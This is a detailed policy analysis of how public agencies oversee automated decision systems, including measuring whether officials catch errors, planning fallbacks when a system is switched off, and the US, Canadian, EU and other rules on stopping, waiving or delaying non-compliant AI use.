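Agencies can easily report how often officials override a system, but that rate alone doesn't show whether officials catch the system's errors. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further violence against victims of domestic abuse. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. This may reflect automation bias, but it depends on how often the system was wrong. If it was wrong in 5% of cases and officers changed exactly those, their oversight was perfect. If it was wrong in 20%, they corrected at most a quarter of the errors. Poland's 0.58% override rate has the same weakness, and what advisers and managers did is stronger evidence against the Polish arrangement.

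Suppose two benefits offices each process 10,000 cases. Officers in each office override 100 of the system's outputs. Of those overrides, 80 correct a mistake and 20 replace a correct output with a wrong decision. The offices differ only in how many of the system's outputs were wrong.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 500 | 90 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
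| Overrides that corrected an error | 80 | 80 |
| Errors that officers missed | 420 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 16% | 89% |
| Wrong decisions after human review | 440 | 30 |

The override rate is 1% in both offices, and 80 of the 100 overrides in each were right, so a manager who reviewed every override would find no difference in quality. The offices differ only in the 9,900 outputs that officers accepted, which an override log does not cover. The second office has a good system and alert staff. In the first, human review has reduced errors from 500 to 440, a small improvement for the work of checking 10,000 files.

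A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake. If managers in the first office demanded an override rate of 3%, officers could reach it by changing 200 more outputs in borderline files where nobody would object, without finding any more of the 420 errors. The EDPS lists both override frequency and the error detection rate as examples of performance indicators, but only the detection rate differs between the offices.

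Override logs are still worth keeping because they show where a system fails. If 60 of the 80 justified overrides concern self-employed applicants, the office can start by checking how the system handles them. The log should record the system's output, the official's decision, the reason for it and the result of any appeal. Logs also show sudden changes in the override rate. If overrides fall by half in the month after managers raise the daily quota, the officers have probably stopped checking.

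### Seeded errors

To find out how many errors officers catch, an office needs cases where it already knows the right answer. One way to get them is to seed errors, by putting deliberately wrong outputs into the officers' normal work without telling them which ones. Airports have done this for years. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes, inserts fictional weapons or explosives into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener straight away whether they spotted the threat.

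If each of the two offices planted 50 wrong outputs among its files, officers in the first would catch about eight and officers in the second about 44. Chance could move either number by a few, but it could not plausibly close a gap that large. The test requires few resources, and it keeps officers more alert because any file might be a test.

The weak point of testing officers with seeded errors is the choice of errors. The results will resemble officers' performance on real mistakes only if the seeded ones are equally hard to spot. A recommendation to deny a pension to a 70-year-old for being too young would be so easy to catch that it would inflate everyone's score. The best source is the office's own history, for instance denials that officers accepted and an appeal body later reversed, with the names and details changed. The seeded errors should also be rare. If one file in five contains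 one, officers will search for them, and their scores will be a poor measure of how they perform in an ordinary week.

The office must make sure that the test harms no real applicant. It can use fictional applicants, or hold back the letter and payment until the test is over. The EDPS recommends these exercises only where the organisation can run them without affecting individuals or harming the operators' performance, and suggests recording both accuracy and speed. The office should at first use the results to assess the arrangement, not individual officers. If officers expect to be disciplined for missing a seeded error, they may override anything that looks slightly unusual, which would increase wrongful overrides. The office should therefore also count how often officers reject correct outputs during the test.

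### Blind re-decision

The other method uses real errors. A second officer decides a random sample of files without seeing the system's output or the first officer's decision, and the office compares the results. Suppose each office samples 500 of the 9,900 outputs that its officers accepted. About 4.2% of the accepted outputs in the first office are wrong, so its sample should contain about 21 errors. The second office's sample should contain one or none.

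The first office can then estimate its catch rate. If 21 errors in 500 files are typical, there are roughly 420 in all 9,900. Adding the 80 that officers corrected gives 500 wrong outputs, of which they caught 16%. If the second office finds no errors in 500 files, the true error rate among accepted outputs could still be as high as about 0.6%. That would mean about 60 missed errors and a catch rate of only 57%. The office would need a larger sample, or seeded errors as well, to show that its officers catch 89% of errors.

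These calculations assume that the second officer is always right, but two competent officers will sometimes disagree about the same file even with no machine involved. The office therefore needs a third opinion on each disagreement, preferably from someone who does not know which decision came from the blind review. It should also have pairs of officers decide some files blind, to measure how often they normally disagree. If they disagree on 5% of files, 25 disagreements in the sample of 500 would be unremarkable, and the office would learn more from the reasons for them than from their number.

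Agreement between the system and an officer who re-decides a case without seeing its output can also mislead. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a body of data protection regulators, warns in a resolution on human oversight that automated systems reproduce the tendencies in their training data. If officers have been too suspicious of self-employed applicants for years and the model has learned from their files, the officer and the system may both deny the same person for the same bad reason, and the test would record a success. The test would be more likely to catch such errors if it used reviewers from another office or compared the decisions with appeal results.

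Some offices could build a version of this into daily work by having officers record a provisional judgment on non-urgent decisions before they see the system's output. The EDPS reports that some clinicians who use AI in radiology already work this way, and that the delay can help to reduce automation bias. The agency can also check the records to see whether officers who were right at first change their minds whenever the system disagrees. But every file takes nearly as long as it would without the system, so an agency that bought the system to save time will probably do this only for a sample or for its most serious decisions.

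The sample should include approvals as well as denials, because applicants rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. A fixed percentage is crude, since 10% of 200 decisions is too few to find a rare error and 10% of a million is more than most offices could review properly. An office would do better to base the number of files on the error rate it wants to detect, then add files from groups where the system has less data or reports low confidence.

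Sampling finds most errors only after the letters have gone out, so the office also has to reopen the affected cases. If the first office corrects only the 21 errors it finds, about 400 people will still have a wrong decision. It would need to search the remaining files for the same faults, and perhaps stop relying on the system for that group of applicants while it does so.

The EDPS also recommends periodically testing operators without the system's support. An officer who can no longer decide a self-employed person's claim unaided has no independent basis for rejecting the system's answer, and could not take over the work if the office had to switch the system off.

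## Keeping the service running when the system is off

An agency that switches off a system still has to handle new applications. Canada's directive has required some departments to plan for this, though the clause has changed several times. The American memo requires a safe stop but includes very little about who then does the work.

### How Canada's clause changed

In its 2021 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to establish "contingency systems and/or processes". At levels III and IV, departments had to have contingency plans, backup systems or both ready in case the automated system was unavailable, but there was no such requirement at levels I and II.

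A department could comply by having only a backup system, which is useful if a server fails. But if a benefits office has switched off its system because the software counts some payments twice, a backup running the same software will make the same error.

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report for the 2022–23 review, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies criticised the wording of the directive's contingency clause. Federal security policy already dealt with continuity, but neither it nor the directive defined "contingency". They suggested rewriting the clause using the vocabulary of the security rules, so that departments could interpret it more easily, coordinate with their security officials and avoid duplicating work.

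The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text required departments with systems at the higher levels to establish "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls". This was stricter than the old duty in one respect, because a backup system could no longer take the place of a plan. But the Secretariat probably regarded it as the same duty reworded, because the continuity clause was not among the five clauses that existing systems had to meet by April 2024, as the Government of Canada comparison of the texts shows.

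A year and a half later, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting the requirement. Its consultation slide deck, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), says this would avoid redundancy with the Policy on Government Security and its supporting instruments.

The deletion probably did not go through, judging by the clause numbers Mabkhout cites. The numbering in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guide to the impact questionnaire also has a gap where the clause would fit, though another new clause could fill it. A department with a level III system should assume that the duty still applies.

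### Is the clause redundant?

The Secretariat's reason has some merit. As Bitar and colleagues describe it, the Policy on Government Security requires the deputy head, the most senior official in a department, to approve a three-year security plan that covers business continuity. A supporting directive on security management requires business continuity plans and arrangements for keeping IT running. A department would therefore have to plan for disruption even if the directive on automated decisions didn't mention it. One plan for a whole service is also easier to keep up to date than separate plans for the service and for one piece of its software.

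But the two sets of rules cover different systems. According to the staff report, the security controls protect the continuity of "critical services and activities". The directive's clause applies based on a system's impact level, which measures how its decisions can affect a person. A system that assesses study permits could reach level III even if no one had classed the permit office as a critical service. If the clause were removed, that office might have no duty to plan.

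The directive makes the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme responsible for compliance, while the security rules assign much of the work to the chief security officer. A security officer can arrange a second data centre but does not control how many caseworkers the programme employs or whether they can still assess a claim by hand.

A duty that exists only in another policy is also easier to lose. The same slide deck proposed removing the directive's requirement to release source code, because the Treasury Board had already rescinded the general rules on releasing it. Officials revising the security policy could similarly drop or narrow its continuity rules for reasons unrelated to automated decisions.

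### Outages and deliberate stops

It matters more whether a plan for an outage would also work for a deliberate stop. Bitar and colleagues thought that the original clause covered both. Their list of possible disruptions includes technical difficulties, pandemics, natural disasters, cyberattacks and "decisions to suspend or modify an automation project". That reading is sensible, since the system is unavailable in either case. But their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's official view, and neither the 2021 nor the 2023 text mentions a decision to suspend.

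A department could therefore write a plan that satisfies the clause but would be nearly useless in a deliberate stop. In an outage, everyone wants the same system back as soon as possible, so the plan can concentrate on restoring it, and staff might reasonably leave routine files until the next day. After a deliberate stop, nobody should restore the system until someone has found and fixed the fault, which could take weeks. The office also has to consider whether the system's earlier decisions were wrong, which an outage plan doesn't need to cover because a power cut doesn't call those decisions into question.

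The clause also leaves out the systems that may most need a fallback. Systems at levels I and II can decide alone, so the department may have kept very few people who know how to do the work, yet the 2021 and 2023 texts require no continuity plan for these systems. At the higher levels, officers still make the final decisions, so at least some trained people remain. The lower levels are presumably exempt because mistakes there do less harm. That reasoning is fair for a single mistake, but a level II service that stops altogether could delay tens of thousands of people.

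The Government of Canada assessment rates the workload tool for benefit claims at level I and accordingly lists "None" under continuity management. This is probably harmless, because officers could take claims in order of arrival if the tool failed. The same entry would be much less reasonable for a level II system that approved or refused the claims itself.

### The American wording

Unlike the Canadian texts, M-25-21 expressly covers deliberate stops, both temporary and permanent. But OMB doesn't explain what "safely" means in the duty to "safely discontinue" a non-compliant use. An agency could apply the word only to the software, and check only that switching off the AI won't corrupt its records or crash the payment system. It could also apply the word to the people who depend on the service. The second reading makes more sense for a memo concerned with access to government services,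 but the wording doesn't require it.

The memo also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, though only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A fail-safe puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong, for example by applying a train's brakes. The harmless state is harder to identify for a benefits system. If payments stop when the system does, people may be unable to pay their rent. A better fail-safe would continue existing payments and send new applications to officers, though it would cause some overpayments. If a tool that screens travellers for security threats stops, the agency might instead want to hold each case until an officer has looked at it.

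The two qualifications, "when practicable" and "consistent with existing agency practices," weaken this duty considerably. The second is worse because it depends on what an agency already does rather than what it could do. An agency that has never kept a fallback could argue that building one would be inconsistent with its practices, so the least prepared agencies would have the strongest excuse. OMB probably meant only to avoid disrupting established safety procedures, but it could have stated that explicitly.

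Contracts can also make it harder to stop using a system. OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22 (2025), tells agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor, with terms on matters such as knowledge transfer and the portability of data and models. These terms mainly help an agency that wants to change suppliers. An agency that has to stop within days more urgently needs to know whether it can turn off the score without losing access to the case files in the same product, and whether it must keep paying for decisions it no longer wants. Agencies would be wise to settle both points before signing, along with a right to export all pending cases in a form that officers can read.

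Canada's 2023 text has a contract rule that could help provide a fallback, although its main purpose seems to be oversight. Departments that use proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. If the latest update introduces a fault, a department may be able to return to the previous version. The 2024 draft would have extended this rule to all software components, including those the government wrote itself. An old version is useful only if it still works with current data and benefit rules, so someone has to test it from time to time.

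### What a credible plan contains

None of these texts describes in detail what a shutdown plan should contain. An official who has to write or judge one could start with who can switch the system off. Canada's 2023 text requires the Treasury Board's approval before a level IV system starts, but does not specify who can stop it. If a department assumed that stopping needed the same approval, a faulty level IV system could keep running until the Board's ministers next met. The plan should name an official who can stop the system without asking anyone, and a substitute for when that official is away. Both need the technical access to do it, which may mean having a phone number for the vendor that is answered at weekends.

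On the day of the stop, the benefits office will have three groups of cases in progress: applications the system has not touched, applications it has scored but no officer has decided, and decisions waiting to be posted. The first group can go straight to officers. The office should remove the scores from the second group before officers open the files, since a discredited score can still influence an officer who sees it. In the third group, the office should hold back denials and check them, but approvals can usually go out, because a late payment is likely to do more harm than an occasional overpayment. These steps depend on records that show which version of the system handled each file. Canada's directive requires departments to document the system's decisions and keep its data traceable, so a compliant department should have those records.

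The plan must then specify which tasks go back to staff. They rarely need to take back everything. If the fault is in the fraud score, for example, a calculator that applies a formula from the statute can stay on. Officers will need written criteria, direct access to the evidence, and practice at deciding claims without the system. The 2023 text of Canada's rules requires training that enables staff to review, explain and oversee the system, and the draft would also have required them to learn to use and maintain it, but neither version requires anyone to practise deciding a claim without it. The office will almost certainly fall behind, so the plan should also set an order of priority, for example by putting applicants with no other income first.

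How long the arrangement can last depends mostly on staffing. Officers can work overtime for two weeks but probably not for three months, and colleagues borrowed from another programme will eventually have to go back. The plan should state how many days the arrangement can last and what happens after that, such as hiring temporary staff or making provisional payments where the law allows them. It should also allow time for the restart. A Canadian department must review and update its impact assessment when the system's functionality changes, so a substantially repaired system may need new paperwork after the engineers have finished.

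Finally, the plan should record when the office last rehearsed it and what happened. Managers can find problems such as missing telephone numbers by talking through the steps in a meeting. But to learn the most important number, how many applications staff can decide in a day without the system, the office has to turn it off for a while, perhaps in one region, and count. A week would give a better estimate than a single day, because people can work unusually hard for a day, and it would also show whether the error rate rises as officers get tired.

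Outsiders will find it hard to judge continuity plans in Canada. The directive requires departments to publish the impact assessment and an expert review, or at least a summary of the review, but the 2023 text does not require them to publish the continuity plan. A published assessment can show whether a department needed a plan, but not how good the plan is. The questionnaire also gives departments little incentive to improve their plans. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guide lists four areas where safeguards earn points: consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Continuity is not among them, so a department that rehearses its fallback every year may get no credit for it.

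### What a stop costs

Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 applications a day and staff can decide only 900 without the system. The backlog grows by 1,100 a day while the system is off and reaches 33,000 after 30 days. Once the system is repaired, the office can decide 2,400 applications a day. New applications take up 2,000 of those decisions, which leaves 400 for the backlog, so clearing it takes about 83 days. Counting the 30-day shutdown, the office has a backlog for nearly four months.

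These figures make the effect on a typical applicant look larger than it is. If the office takes applications in order of arrival, nobody waits more than about 17 days. Everyone who applies during those four months, about 225,000 people, waits in the queue for just over eight days on average, or about 1.9 million days in total.

The table shows how the cost changes with the length of the stop and the number of decisions staff can make. The other figures stay the same.

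| Staff decisions per day | Length of stop | Backlog at restart | Days to clear it | Total days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 days | 11,000 | 28 | 0.2 million |
| 900 | 30 days | 33,000 | 83 | 1.9 million |
| 900 | 60 days | 66,000 | 165 | 7.4 million |
| 1,400 | 30 days | 18,000 | 45 | 0.7 million |

Doubling the length of the stop quadruples the total waiting, because more people join the queue and each of them waits longer. A short stop therefore causes fairly little waiting. An official who suspects a serious fault can switch the system off for a few days while someone investigates, and the office will recover within weeks.

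The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on how fast the restored service works. At 2,050 decisions a day, only 50 would go towards the backlog, and clearing 33,000 would take 660 days. Such a slow pace is a realistic danger, because officers ought to check the system's outputs more carefully just after a serious fault has been found, and that will slow them down.

Whether the office should stop the system depends partly on these effects. Suppose the repair takes 30 days whether or not the system stays on, and a wrongly denied applicant goes without money for 240 days before an appeal succeeds. If the system wrongly denies 2% of the 60,000 people who apply in that month, leaving it on means 1,200 people go without their benefit for a total of 288,000 days. Stopping it causes 1.9 million days of waiting, so on this measure the office should keep it on. If the system wrongly denies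 20%, leaving it on causes 2.9 million days without benefits, and the office should stop it. The two totals are equal at an error rate of about 13%.

If staff could decide 1,400 applications a day, the break-even point would be about 5%. A better fallback therefore makes it reasonable to stop a system for faults that a badly prepared office would have to tolerate. The comparison is crude because it assumes that officers and the repaired system make no mistakes, and it counts a day of waiting as equally bad for everyone, including applicants who turn out to be ineligible. It probably also favours leaving the system on, because most people can cope with an eight-day delay much better than with eight months without income, and some of those wrongly denied will never appeal. The law may also require an office to stop the system regardless of this calculation.

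Often the office can avoid the choice by stopping the system for only some applicants. If the double counting affects only the self-employed, and they make up 300 of the 2,000 daily applications, officers could decide those by hand while the system handles the rest. This would avoid a backlog if the office could free enough officers from other work. The office has to know which group is affected and be able to exclude that group in the software.

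A permanent stop is different because the system will not come back to clear the queue. At 900 decisions a day, the backlog would pass 400,000 within a year. To keep up, the office would need either more than twice its present capacity or another tool that complies with the rules. Until it has one of these, it can suspend the system for a few weeks but cannot practically discontinue it.

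## Deciding to stop a system, waive a requirement or allow more time

A good fallback makes it practical for an agency to switch a system off, but an official still has to decide whether the rules require it. The American rules are the most detailed on this point. Under M-25-21, an agency that does not meet the requirements for a high-impact use has to fix the problem, get a waiver or stop the use.

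### The American rule, step by step

The official first confirms that the use is high-impact and that no determination or pilot exemption takes it outside the rules. The agency must then carry out seven minimum practices, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out in section 4(b) of the memo:

1. Test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or data can query the AI and study its outputs instead.
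2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically. It covers the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and likely effects on the public, with a schedule for reassessment. It also includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible.
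4. Train, assess and oversee the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

If the agency has missed any of these and has no waiver for it, it must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". For example, an agency without a waiver would have to stop using even a very accurate fraud model if nobody had trained the officers who use it. It could switch the model back on once it had trained them, so the stop will normally be temporary.

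Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. The sentence about stopping gives no separate date. The sensible reading is that existing systems could run until the deadline, because a table at the end of the memo allows 365 days for implementing the practices. The duty continued after that day, so an agency that complied in April but let its training lapse in October would have to restore the training or stop using the system.

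The memo also requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. OMB leaves agencies to decide what level is appropriate. Read literally, the first requirement is only to have a plan, although a plan that nobody intended to use would be pointless.

This lets an agency keep using a poor system if its paperwork is complete. Suppose tests show that a quarter of a model's fraud flags are wrong. The agency can record the figure in the impact assessment, and an official can sign to accept the risk. Under Office of Management and Budget policy, that official should be at the lowest appropriate level and preferably accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. That might be the manager of the fraud unit, who probably understands the work better than anyone else in the agency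 but also has the most to lose from a shutdown.

### What the agency has to switch off

The requirements cover "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", so the agency can keep the rest of the computer system. Suppose a model gives each benefit claim a fraud score, and separate software holds the payment if the score is above 80. The model implements AI, and the payment hold relies on it, even though a programmer wrote the rule by hand. When the agency turns off the model, it must also turn off the hold or base it on something else.

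The memo does not expressly address whether officers may keep using a model's existing scores after the agency turns it off. The better reading is that they must stop, because decisions based on those scores still rely on AI. If officers kept using the scores for another three months, for example, the model would still be affecting decisions. An agency could argue, however, that it has discontinued the functionality once the model stops producing new output.

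### What changed from the 2024 memo

OMB's earlier memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to implement the minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 December 2024, or stop using the AI until they complied. The draft had set the deadline at 1 August. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to 208 public submissions, explains that the office added four months because many commenters thought August was too early.

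Agencies could also ask OMB to extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use that could not feasibly comply. The agency had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and provide a plan for meeting every requirement. Extensions could not be renewed, so the last would have expired by 1 December 2025.

M-25-21 has no extension clause, but it still gave agencies more time, because its deadline was four months after the last possible extension under the previous memo would have ended.

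The two memos also differ in the reasons for which an agency has to stop.

| Reason to stop | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has not carried out the minimum practices | Must stop until it complies | Kept: must safely discontinue the AI functionality |
| The risks are unacceptable and the agency cannot reduce them enough | Must stop as soon as practicable | Kept in shorter form: must cease use if proper risk mitigation is not possible |
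| The benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks | Should not use the AI | Dropped |
| Tests do not show that the AI brings its expected benefits with its risks under control | Should not use the AI | Dropped, although agencies must still test |
| The agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination (rights-impacting AI only) | Must cease using it for decisions, or safely discontinue it if the problem appears later | No separate duty |
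| Feedback leads the agency to conclude that the AI does more harm than good (rights-impacting AI only) | Should not use the AI | Dropped, although feedback must inform decisions |

Three of the old rules used "should" where the others used "must", so an agency might have treated them as advice. OMB apparently did not see the rule on benefits that way. Its reply to the comments described the memo as directing agencies not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. OMB was less strict about feedback, explaining that complaints alone would not oblige an agency to stop using the AI. The agency had to conclude for itself that the AI was doing more harm than good.

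The discrimination rules are a bigger loss because both were mandatory. Agencies must still describe how they plan to reduce unlawful discrimination and look for possible breaches of civil rights law. The general duty to stop when they cannot reduce a risk would probably cover a serious case, and discrimination remains illegal under other laws. But the memo no longer expressly connects a failure to fix discrimination with switching the AI off.

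M-24-10 also required agencies to test rights-impacting AI for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult affected communities before using it. While using it, they had to monitor it for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions in which it had played a part, have a person consider appeals and, where practicable, let people opt out. The Office of Management and Budget later extended the requirements for human review and appeals to all high-impact AI, but replaced consultation with a chance to send feedback and dropped the individual notice. Someone whose claim an agency has refused as fraudulent can therefore still appeal, but may not know that a score played a part in the refusal.

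The independent reviewer also lost influence. Under OMB's 2024 rules, someone who had not helped develop the AI had to review the documents to ensure that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. If the reviewer was not satisfied, the agency had not completed the practice and could not lawfully use the AI without a waiver or an extension. Under M-25-21, the reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, but the official who receives these comments can still accept the risk.

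Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* also finds similar elements, but calls the new approach more flexible and agency-driven. The Federation's description fits the duty to stop better, because OMB kept the main rule almost intact but removed most of the rules that required an agency to judge whether the AI was worth using.

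### How waivers work

A waiver lets an agency keep using high-impact AI without following one or more of the minimum practices. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other officials, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The Office of Management and Budget permits a waiver if meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

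To waive a requirement, the Chief AI Officer must make a written finding, supported by a risk assessment of the system in its actual context. The waiver covers a specific application or component, so an agency cannot exempt its whole fraud programme with one general statement. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers, reassess each one if conditions change significantly and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency publishes a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, as far as law and policy allow, or states that it has none active.

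These rules are nearly the same as those in M-24-10. Some commenters on the 2023 draft of that memo thought it gave Chief AI Officers too much discretion. They suggested time limits, periodic reviews, publication of waiver requests or a ban on waivers. OMB responded by adding the annual certification and the public summary. It did not give anyone outside the agency the power to refuse a waiver, and OMB learns of each waiver only after the Chief AI Officer has granted it. M-25-21 also makes this officer the "champion" of the agency's AI goals, so the official who promotes AI can also excuse it from the safeguards.

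The first ground is fairly easy to defend. An AI tool might shut down dangerous machinery when it detects a person nearby. If the agency required an operator to approve each shutdown, someone could die before the operator responded.

A Chief AI Officer may waive "one or more of the requirements in this section", and the duty to discontinue non-compliant AI is in the same section. An agency could therefore try to waive that duty. But the waiver paragraph's heading refers only to waivers from minimum practices, and it is the better guide to what OMB meant. On that reading, the agency has to name each practice it wants to skip and justify skipping it.

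### When an agency depends on the system

The second ground is more troublesome. Suppose two benefits agencies of the same size have both failed to test the same fraud model properly. One uses it on 5% of claims and has kept enough investigators to work without it. The other uses it on every claim and has let most of its investigators go. The second agency can show much more easily that its operations would suffer without the model, even though a fault in the model would affect 20 times as many of its claimants.

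The more an agency depends on a system, the easier it is to justify a waiver. An agency that has spent money on a fallback therefore has a weaker case than one that has not. The agency without a fallback might even cite its lack of investigators as evidence, although it chose not to have them.

A strict reading of the memo would reduce this problem, because the impediment must come from meeting the requirement, not from switching off the AI. Half a day's training for each officer is unlikely to stop a benefits agency from working, even one that could not function for a day without its model. The agency should therefore have to explain why the training, the test or the appeal process would disrupt its work. But once a deadline has passed and the practice is still incomplete, the immediate alternative to a waiver is a shutdown, and the agency will naturally emphasise the disruption a shutdown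 would cause. A reader of a published waiver should check whether it describes that disruption or the disruption from meeting the requirement.

Agencies can reasonably reply to this criticism that a sudden stop can harm the people the rule is meant to protect. For the benefits office whose staff could decide only 900 applications a day, a 30-day stop did more harm than leaving the system on unless the system wrongly denied more than about 13% of applicants. OMB recognised this danger in a 2024 footnote that made agencies responsible for working out how to decommission AI already in use "without significant disruptions to essential government functions". On this point, M-25-21 contains only the word "safely".

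The reply is persuasive about how fast an agency should stop, but much less so as a reason for an open-ended waiver. An agency that needs four months to hire investigators and finish its tests needs a delay with a fixed end, which is roughly what the old extension provided. The extension required approval from outside the agency and a plan for full compliance, and it lasted at most a year. A waiver needs no such plan, and the Chief AI Officer can certify it again every year. Because OMB dropped extensions and kept waivers, agencies with a short-term problem are left to use waivers, which can easily become permanent.

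Chief AI Officers can partly make up for this themselves. They can revoke a waiver at any time, so they can also write one that ends on a set date. In a good waiver on the second ground, the agency would commit to finishing the missing practice by that date and describe how it will protect claimants in the meantime, for example by having an officer check every flagged claim before anyone holds a payment. The agency should also explain how it will become less dependent on the system. If the agency has no more investigators at the first annual certification than when it got the waiver, the Chief AI Officer should be reluctant to renew it.

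An agency might also keep using a system without complying or getting a waiver. One commenter on the 2023 draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the authority to order agencies to stop using AI. OMB answered that its authority came from the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and its older powers over federal information policy. The duty to stop is automatic on paper, but OMB declined to commit in advance to penalties, such as making budget approval depend on compliance, so someone still has to enforce it.

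### What triggers a stop elsewhere

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to suspend it if they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies whether or not the system's safeguards are complete. Deployers must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. A benefits office would not need proof that the system had harmed someone before suspending it, and no official there could waive the duty.

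Under this approach, an office that monitors its system badly may never find a reason to suspend it. The American rule would apply to that office because of its poor monitoring, even if nobody had noticed any harm. It is less useful against an agency that has monitored carefully, found a serious fault and decided to accept it. The European rule is strongest in that case, so a government could sensibly have both.

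Article 26 will not apply for a while, because the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A system that assesses eligibility for public benefits would normally count as stand-alone.

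New York briefly had a stricter rule. The state's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, required agencies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. That would have settled the question of old fraud scores. But legislators amended the act early in 2025 and seem to have removed the duty to stop. The new version is mainly about disclosing automated tools used in employment decisions and keeping a state inventory of AI.

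Australia relies more on the judgment of named officials. The second version of its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires agencies to assess the impact of certain uses of AI and make particular people accountable for them. It appears to leave the decision to stop using a system largely to those people and their superiors. This is more flexible than the American rule, but an outsider would find it harder to show that an agency should have stopped using a system.

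Canada's directive has no automatic stop either, at least in the 2023 text. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is stricter before launch, when a department needs a published impact assessment and, at levels III and IV, senior approval. Once the system is running, a breach has only general consequences under the Financial Administration Act. A separate compliance framework lists these for institutions and for individuals. The Treasury Board might be able to use them to get a system switched off, but it would have to decide to do so.

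The November 2024 draft would have changed little about this. In it, the Government of Canada proposed that the Chief Information Officer monitor how departments implement the directive and recommend actions to them. The draft did not explicitly require switching a system off, though that might sometimes be the only way to meet the draft's requirement to correct problems.

A Canadian department that cannot meet a requirement can seek an exception. In its scope guide, the Government of Canada tells the department to identify the requirement and explain why it cannot comply. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request, which then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The board's involvement improves on the American waiver because the department cannot excuse itself. But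 the guide does not list acceptable grounds, set an end date or require the department to publish the exception.

Canadian deadlines also work differently. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended the directive in 2023, it gave existing systems a year to meet five of the clauses and new systems six months to comply, but it did not require systems that missed the deadline to stop. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a software company's guide to the June 2026 deadline, notes that the directive's own reviews have identified the lack of independent enforcement as a limitation. A department that missed that deadline was out of compliance, but its system probably kept running unless someone chose to act.

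### A failed review a month before the deadline

Suppose an American benefits agency has used a fraud-detection model for two years. The model flags 1,000 claims a month, including 300 from self-employed people, and the agency holds each flagged payment for about 30 days while an investigator checks the claim. OMB presumes that fraud detection is a high-impact use, and the agency uses the model's scores to decide whose payments to hold.

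On 3 March 2026 the independent reviewer reports that the agency has tested the model only on employees' claims. The reviewer has also checked 200 flagged claims from self-employed people and found that 150 were honest. The team thinks it needs two months to test and repair the model, but the deadline is 3 April.

The agency cannot get an extension under M-25-21, which does not offer one. It would also have been too late under M-24-10, because extension applications closed about six weeks before that memo's compliance deadline. The pilot exemption covers proposed uses, so it would not apply to a model that has been running for two years. A determination would be hard to justify while the scores still trigger payment holds. The agency has five remaining options.

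| Option | Who decides | When it is lawful | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the tests by 3 April | The project team, then the official who accepts the risk | The tests cover self-employed people and the agency has completed the other practices | Test results, a plan to reduce the risks, and an updated impact assessment with the reviewer's comments and a signature |
| Accept the risk | The official who accepts the risk | The agency really has carried out all seven practices | The reviewer's comments and a signature in the impact assessment |
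| Waive the testing requirement | The Chief AI Officer | One of the two grounds applies | A written finding supported by a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and annual certification |
| Use the model only for employees' claims | The agency, then the official who accepts the risk | The existing tests are good enough for employees | An updated impact assessment for the narrower use, with a new signature |
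| Suspend the model | The agency | Always | No special form, but the agency should correct its AI use case inventory |

The first option is worth trying only if the team can do two months' work in one without sacrificing quality. The agency could test the model in time and repair it later, but it would then have complete test results showing that the model performs badly. The memo might still allow an official to accept that risk, but the decision would be uncomfortable to defend.

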